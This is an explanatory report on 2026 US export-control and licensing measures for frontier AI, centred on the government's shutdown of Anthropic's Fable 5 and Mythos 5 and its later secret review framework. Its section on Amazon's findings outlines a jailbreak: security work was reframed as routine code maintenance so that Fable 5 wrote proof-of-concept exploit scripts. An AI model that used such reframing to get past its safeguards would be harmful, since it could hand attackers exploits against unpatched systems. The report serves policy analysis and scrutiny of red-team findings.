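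| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Supply-chain risk, no milder option | Agency head | Notice to the supplier, which officials can delay in an emergency | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Purchasing conditions | Only that the agency needs the term | Contracting agency | Terms appear in the contract documents | Bid protests and contract claims |

### From reporting on models to controlling access

The first use of these powers on frontier models only required companies to give the government information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, describe how they protected it, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a rough proxy for ability, set above the models then on the market. Officials gained no power to stop the release of a model that crossed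 it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

A week earlier, Commerce had gone further by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule under export law. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule placed the first export controls on model weights, using the same training threshold. Companies could not send the weights of such models to China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt. The rule did not stop foreign customers from querying models hosted on American servers.

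The Trump administration formally rescinded this rule only in November 2026, though many accounts say it did so in 2025. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce announced in a press release on 13 May that it planned to withdraw the rule. Commerce also said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, so the regulations contained an unenforced control on model weights for 18 months. The control would have been little use anyway when officials wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, because a developer that sells access over the internet does not hand over the weights.

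Officials who want to stop foreigners from using such a model need to show that something other than its weights counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two candidates, one of which is the model's output. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed help with a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would justify blocking particular answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters can't be trusted to catch those answers.

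The other candidate is access itself, but older guidance weakens the government's case. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer run software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the BIS website. In 2016 BIS added that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison favours the companies, although distillation probably gets easier as models improve, and a court might give that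 some weight.

Congress has considered supplying the missing power through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled items when foreign use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). It was still awaiting a Senate vote in late November (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

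Companies argue that nobody would pass a bill to grant a power Commerce already had. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, and a bill that only one chamber has approved does not change the law.

On 19 November 2026, BIS put into force a rule requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this authority. BIS now says its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. The rule took effect before the comment period ended, and it gives BIS a new ground for is-informed letters. It covers rented chips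 rather than finished models, but it will make it easier for BIS to redefine other kinds of remote access.

### Requests with a power behind them

Officials can sometimes get companies to cooperate without issuing an order. In June 2026 the president set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show their models to the government before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how BIS could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they don't come forward.

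A request of this kind skips most of the steps that Nvidia went through. Officials make no finding, cite no statute and issue no order, so a court has no document to review. The formal power must still exist, or at least plausibly exist, because a developer that was sure of winning in court could ignore the request. An untested power can be more useful to officials than one that judges have defined. If a developer sued over the meaning of "export", a loss would strengthen every later request and a win would take away the force of many, so neither side has much reason to risk a ruling.

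The Constitution limits informal government pressure on companies. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. To rely on the case, a developer would have to show that the government's request was really a threat and that it was aimed at speech. It would also have to decide whether suing was worth the damage to its relations with its regulator and possibly its largest customer.

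### Free speech limits

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech in most circumstances, and programmers have used it to challenge export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because arms-export rules required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that source code was speech, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1999, though the ruling never became binding precedent. In other cases, courts have accepted that code can be speech while letting the government regulate what the code does.

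Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads as an argument. They also think the text a model produces is probably protected as the user's speech. They acknowledge the objection that judges will find it harder to separate function from expression than they did with encryption, because a language model's function is to produce language.

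If models are protected as speech, a rule that developers need a licence before release is a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it occurs. Courts allow such licensing only with clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. An is-informed letter does badly on all four, which makes it quick to issue but vulnerable to legal challenge. BIS need not publish a standard for granting the licence, Congress has removed most judicial review, and the company must apply and wait.

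The government's best reply is that it is restricting hacking, whatever text the model produces. If a court agreed that the control ignored the content of speech, it would apply a more lenient test and would not require the safeguards. Mark and Scher think a well-designed licensing law would survive either way, but that Congress would have to pass it, because courts are reluctant to read powers of great economic importance into old statutes. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI development, so the paper's warnings about legal obstacles are more persuasive than its optimism that a licensing law would survive.

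Classifying AI research would be harder to defend. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing such a ban only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, and in 2025 they doubted that the evidence about AI could meet that standard. The browser flaws that Anthropic's models found in 2026 are far more concrete evidence than a court would have had in 2025, but software makers can patch flaws, so the harm is hard to call irreparable.

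The government has met the test once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information.

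## What happened when the US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked much security work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic had US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute try to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company claims in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government then approved the release. A source close to Anthropic makes a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company gave notice several times and the government didn't object.

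### From a phone call to a shutdown

That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because hackers could use such models against banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan (2026) for *The week that changed AI*. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

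The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government considered Fable's export a threat. The call could have followed hours of talks, but such talks are hard to reconcile with this last account.

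The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

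Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend for talks, which had stalled by Tuesday, 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

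### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, wrote the most detailed outside review of Amazon's report. Anthropic had given her a copy and asked for her opinion. As far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read it.

In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly documented flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

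The dispute is mainly about those scripts. To show that a patch works, a tester often has to trigger the flaw on the unpatched version. A program that does this, called a proof of concept, helps defenders, but it can also help attackers reach unpatched machines. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), several people familiar with Amazon's concerns say these centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept.

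David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes. Sacks wrote that he had pieced it together from conversations inside and outside government, which means much of his account is second-hand. Unnamed officials gave Axios more details. Anthropic gave its own account in a statement on the day of the order and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June.

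| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | Abilities that Sacks compared to a working cyberweapon | Routine defensive work: finding flaws and, in one case, code demonstrating how to exploit one |
| Whether other models could do the same | No other model had reached the level of Mythos | Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested reproduced the demonstration |
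| What officials asked for | Repair the safeguards or withdraw the model | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
| Why Anthropic did not comply | Amodei put a consumer product ahead of safety | A narrow jailbreak doesn't justify recalling a model, and no developer can prevent them all |

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that other models had the same abilities. Its tests included its own small Haiku 4.5 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These were the company's own tests, but Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making the same point. The most telling support is a *New York Times* report, cited by Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

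The administration's comparison was instead about the full power of the underlying model, so both comparisons can be correct. A gap in the safeguards of a very capable model is more worrying than the same gap in a weak one, because it might lead to a bigger gap. Anthropic's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many harmless requests near the boundary as a margin for error. The company argues that Amazon's technique reached only this margin, which fits Moussouris's description. Officials had little time to check this on 12 June.

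Anthropic's June statements also differ slightly from each other. On the day of the order, it described a few minor flaws, all already known, but did not mention the demonstration code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. The other models could all write the same code, so the omission doesn't change the comparison with them, but it made the situation sound simpler than it was.

Sacks's charge that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is partly right. Anthropic could hardly have finished a fix that Friday afternoon, since it later needed about two weeks to produce an improved classifier. The only way to comply that day was to withdraw the models, which Anthropic refused to do voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. This is the administration's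 fairest complaint, since a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than the order did. But Anthropic says it was told to recall a product over a threat that nobody would explain.

Both the government and Anthropic cite CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. At the House hearing in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public record doesn't show whether CAISI already held that view on 12 June. If it did, officials either overruled their own testers or relied on something else. If CAISI reached the view during the later talks, officials issued the order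 without that assessment, about a day after Jassy's call. Anthropic is also paraphrasing a judgement that favours it, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

Moussouris isn't a neutral judge either, because Anthropic chose her and she publicly campaigned against the order. According to Kahn, a source quoted by Axios said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that her involvement had inflamed the dispute. That objection is about her politics and doesn't address her technical description.

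Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a shutdown damaged its own investment. That makes it less likely that Amazon was plotting against a rival. Rasser (2026), who works at a think tank on technology and security, objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that one company's private report about another reached a cabinet secretary, and a shutdown followed without independent validation or a public record. Rasser thinks this procedure was a failure even if the report was right.

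### Did the letter have a legal basis?

In the letter, Lutnick cited section 4817, which allows interim controls on emerging technology, and section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency process and public comment that this power requires and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic. Kessler testified that Commerce's letters need no sign-off from other departments, but he was comparing them with ordinary licence applications, so his testimony doesn't fully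 answer the members' questions. Commerce could argue that interim controls are useless if officials must first complete a slow process, but Congress wrote the power for technology that officials had already identified.

Under the military-intelligence rule, officials had to find a risk involving listed countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give such a finding some factual basis. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country, a scope the firm calls unprecedented. Just Security points out that is-informed letters normally restrict dealings with particular buyers.

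The best defence of the letter's breadth rests on Anthropic's admission that it could not verify its users' nationality. If so, an order against Chinese and Russian users would have stopped only those who were honest about who they were. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online software that a spy might want. It also undermines the line Lutnick drew, because a careless or disloyal American can pass a model's answers to a foreign government as easily as a Canadian can.

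It is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. Under the regulations, technology has to serve some other item, but according to Mayer Brown, the letter doesn't name one. The definition of technology does include the word "models", and has since at least 1996. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also invoke an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, but that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument that its customers never receive the software.

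The hardest question for the government is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Lutnick wrote the order to cover sending the model abroad and releasing it to foreigners inside the United States. But a customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question gets only text back, and Commerce's guidance had long treated such remote access as outside its rules.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that people abroad can now use an ability without possessing the technology behind it, which gives the government's position some substance. A foreign spy can use a program that finds flaws whether it runs in Virginia or in Moscow. If export law exists to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries, a reading that ignores hosted services leaves a large gap. This is a strong argument for a new statute, and the House passed a bill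 in January, but it is a weaker argument that the existing statute already covers the case. Commerce could also rely on the theories that a model's answers are technology, or that foreigners can use them to copy the model, though the letter covers the models as a whole, not particular answers.

The letter's legal basis is much stronger for the foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights. Giving a foreigner access to weights probably does count as releasing technology, according to Harvard Law Review. But Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 in the letter of 26 June, so he gave up his strongest legal claim and kept the weaker ones.

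Lawyers disagreed about whether the government's legal authority would hold up in court. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the authority was plausible. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". The letter's text makes Bullock's view seem more accurate, at least for ordinary customers.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

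Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

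Legion made three main arguments. It said the order exceeded the export statute because remote use of a model is not an export. It also said the sanctions statute could not support the order because Fable 5 and its answers counted as informational materials. Finally, it relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential of Legion's arguments and notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs in February.

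The government could have argued that a customer has no right to a particular product, and that judges should hesitate to second-guess an urgent finding about foreign intelligence services. No court ruled on those arguments. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. It therefore remains unsettled whether using a hosted model is an export.

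The ending shows how hard this kind of order is to challenge. Customers lose their reason to sue once officials lift the order, and the developer has its relations with the government to protect. When The Next Web asked Anthropic about Legion's complaint, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

### The terms of restoration

Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to a copy of the letter cited in Axios'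 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick's letter of 30 June withdrew the controls and recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two of Legion's lawyers, objects that the letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The lawyers had an interest in the dispute, but the gap they describe is real, because Commerce alone would judge whether Anthropic had kept its promises, and the detailed terms of those promises are not public.

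As its side of the arrangement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company doesn't say how many more. Users are told when a request is blocked, and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that reproduced the results of Amazon's report in Anthropic's tests, so by Anthropic's own evidence the new classifier denies attackers very little. Its main value may be in stopping people from using the same technique to reach more dangerous abilities.

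Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was apparently wrong about the first part, at least for this technique, and right about the second. In July she complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were stopping defenders and wasting computing power while adversaries carried on.

The company also promised round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reporting channels, a programme inviting outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, and a shared scale for grading their severity. It will give government testers earlier and wider pre-release access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power. It will also tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. Some of these promises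 extended testing arrangements that were nearly two years old, but Anthropic was now making them to a government that could switch its models off.

### Why did officials act?

Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations that people in Silicon Valley were discussing in June: the jailbreak, Anthropic's quarrel with the administration, and Anthropic's sharing of Mythos with a South Korean company without White House permission. Each has some support in the public record.

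The timing suggests that the jailbreak prompted the order. Officials had known about Fable 5 before its release but acted only after Amazon and others called. They first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the technique. But the jailbreak doesn't explain well why the order also covered Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, whereas Mythos already ran with fewer safeguards for customers Anthropic had vetted, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards was not an obvious reason to take Mythos from them.

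Concern about who was receiving Mythos explains that part better. According to *The Washington Post*, as Herrera and Nolan summarise it, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any basis for the suspicion. The same article reports that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. *The New York Times*, as Christakis cites it, reports that the agency took no part in the decision itself. Both reports could be accurate, since the agency could have pressed for controls without taking part in the decision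 to impose them.

The partial restoration also suggests that officials were worried about who had access to the models. They returned Mythos 5 first, to a list of American organisations, and left the better-protected Fable 5 offline. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. But Anthropic told Semafor that officials never raised this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. This is some evidence against the motive too, because it would be odd for officials worried mainly about access not to tell the company that could have restricted it.

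The argument that the order was retaliation rests on the events surrounding it. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. No other developer received a similar letter at the time, although other models could do what Amazon had shown. Fortune (2026) reports that two days after the order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote of the decision to exclude the company that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Senator Mark Warner noted in CyberScoop that the administration had loosened other export controls and made no secret of its hostility to Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the order looked like a vendetta even if the security concern was legitimate.

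Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. His denial is little evidence by itself, but other facts weaken the case that the order was retaliation. Hegseth was celebrating his own earlier decision, and the order came from a different department. Officials ended the controls within three weeks, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Because this happened after the order, it doesn't prove that officials would have treated OpenAI the same way two weeks earlier, but it shows that their concern extended beyond one company.

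The most likely explanation combines these motives. Officials acted when they did because of the jailbreak, and they probably gave Anthropic little benefit of the doubt because they distrusted it over the unapproved sharing and the older quarrel. A finding of pretext would require evidence that they knew the danger was false, and no public evidence shows that. If some of them later considered the Amazon document misleading, that suggests a hasty mistake more than deliberate deception. Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its reasons and stating whether they applied to rival models.

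### The effect outside the United States

The order cut off organisations working to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating them, The Next Web reports. Security teams at foreign banks and hospitals could no longer use Fable 5. The order did not apply to American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that nationality is a strange way to screen for dangerous use. A former US official complained to *The New York Times* that American policy allowed the sale of advanced AI chips to China but kept Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

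French politicians with otherwise opposing views reacted similarly. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony. A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for more technological independence.

Christakis criticised the order but rejects the idea that it targeted Europe. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, Americans included. When that failed, they used export control, the quickest tool they had, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. His argument about intent is persuasive, but foreign customers lost the models either way and had no standing in the talks that restored them.

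Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, says this leaves other countries to choose between American models that they might lose overnight and domestic or open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which are somewhat less capable and carry risks of their own. Both he and Rasser expect some countries to choose the domestic or open-weight models, which would frustrate Washington's aim of having allies rely on American technology. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with the models still offline, Amodei urged the leaders not to let their approaches to AI regulation diverge.

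The controls ended on 30 June, removing the licence requirement for users everywhere, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and was still coordinating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, could regain access.

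## Did voluntary review become a licence to release?

By the time Anthropic's models came back in July 2026, the US government was also influencing when other developers released theirs. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning companies wait for government consent before releasing a model although no law requires it. The administration says companies take part by choice. The events behind this disagreement began about six weeks before the June shutdown.

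### An objection without a legal power

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos Preview, beyond the 50 or so that already had it. Administration officials told the company that they opposed the plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. One reason was security, because unauthorised users in a private online forum had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, as Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own access. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington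 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The worry about computing power has little to do with how dangerous the model is. The government was a customer that wanted good service, and it could raise that concern in the same conversation as a security objection. An outsider can't tell how much each reason counted.

Officials cited no statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and that Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead. The company held back to avoid worsening relations with an administration whose defence department it was already fighting in court. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

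The objection wasn't final, and by June officials had reportedly approved the list of 111 organisations. If so, they were approving customers for one company's product without any published rule for such approvals.

### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off signing an earlier draft in May, saying he didn't want to slow innovation. That draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. According to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks dropped his opposition when the review period was cut to 30 days.

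Section 3 is the key part of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials.

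The other was a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as covered. If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) shows that the order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not specify when the public gets the model, who qualifies as a trusted partner, or what happens if officials still have concerns after 30 days. A developer and the government could in principle limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

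In section 3(c), Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve new models as the FDA must approve new drugs. It adds that a mandatory system would need exactly this kind of tool, a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

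The disclaimer applies only to "this section", and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. The president also gave up little by including the disclaimer, because he had cited no statute that would have let him require licences.

The order also shifted testing towards agencies that work in secret. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, could previously share its findings with the public and other researchers. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, another *Wall Street Journal* story published by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally.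 Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI already did.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The company wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities and, at their request, was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both the company's statement and Altman's.

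OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether officials only received the list of partners or chose who was on it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities that the federal government had vetted. Such vetting would bring the episode much closer to licensing, since a company that only reports its customers' names still decides who they are.

The request also divided the president's allies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks warns that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Investors quoted in the article mostly wanted known rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

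On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restricted phase lasted about two weeks. Altman now called the process "very productive" and described it as "our first time through it", which suggests he expected to go through it again. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

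That denial may be literally true, since officials could ask for a delay and later stop asking, as they did, without anyone signing an approval. But a developer choosing a launch date would see little difference between getting permission and no longer facing an objection, especially two weeks after a rival had lost its best models.

In June, officials used an export-control letter against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, which carried weight because of the letter. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) is slightly off when it argues that the government had used its "voluntary" system to shape the release of two models within weeks. If there was a licence in June, it came from the letter and the request together more than from the text of Executive Order 14409.

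### The framework nobody may read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House kept the framework private even though only its tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies and said they would not publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. This added to concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

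A White House spokesperson defended the decision, saying that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for publication. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else without knowledge of the rules. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026).

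Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four agencies. The government answered in mid-September with 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

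On 30 October the national cyber director's office replied that it had found 30 such records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to supply, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

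Officials withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal discussion. The first and third are puzzling. The framework was reportedly unclassified in August, so either it contains some classified passages or officials classified it later. If the withheld text is the finished one that officials presented to companies, "internal discussion" is an odd description of it. A judge may still accept the exemptions, because courts usually defer to the government on classified information.

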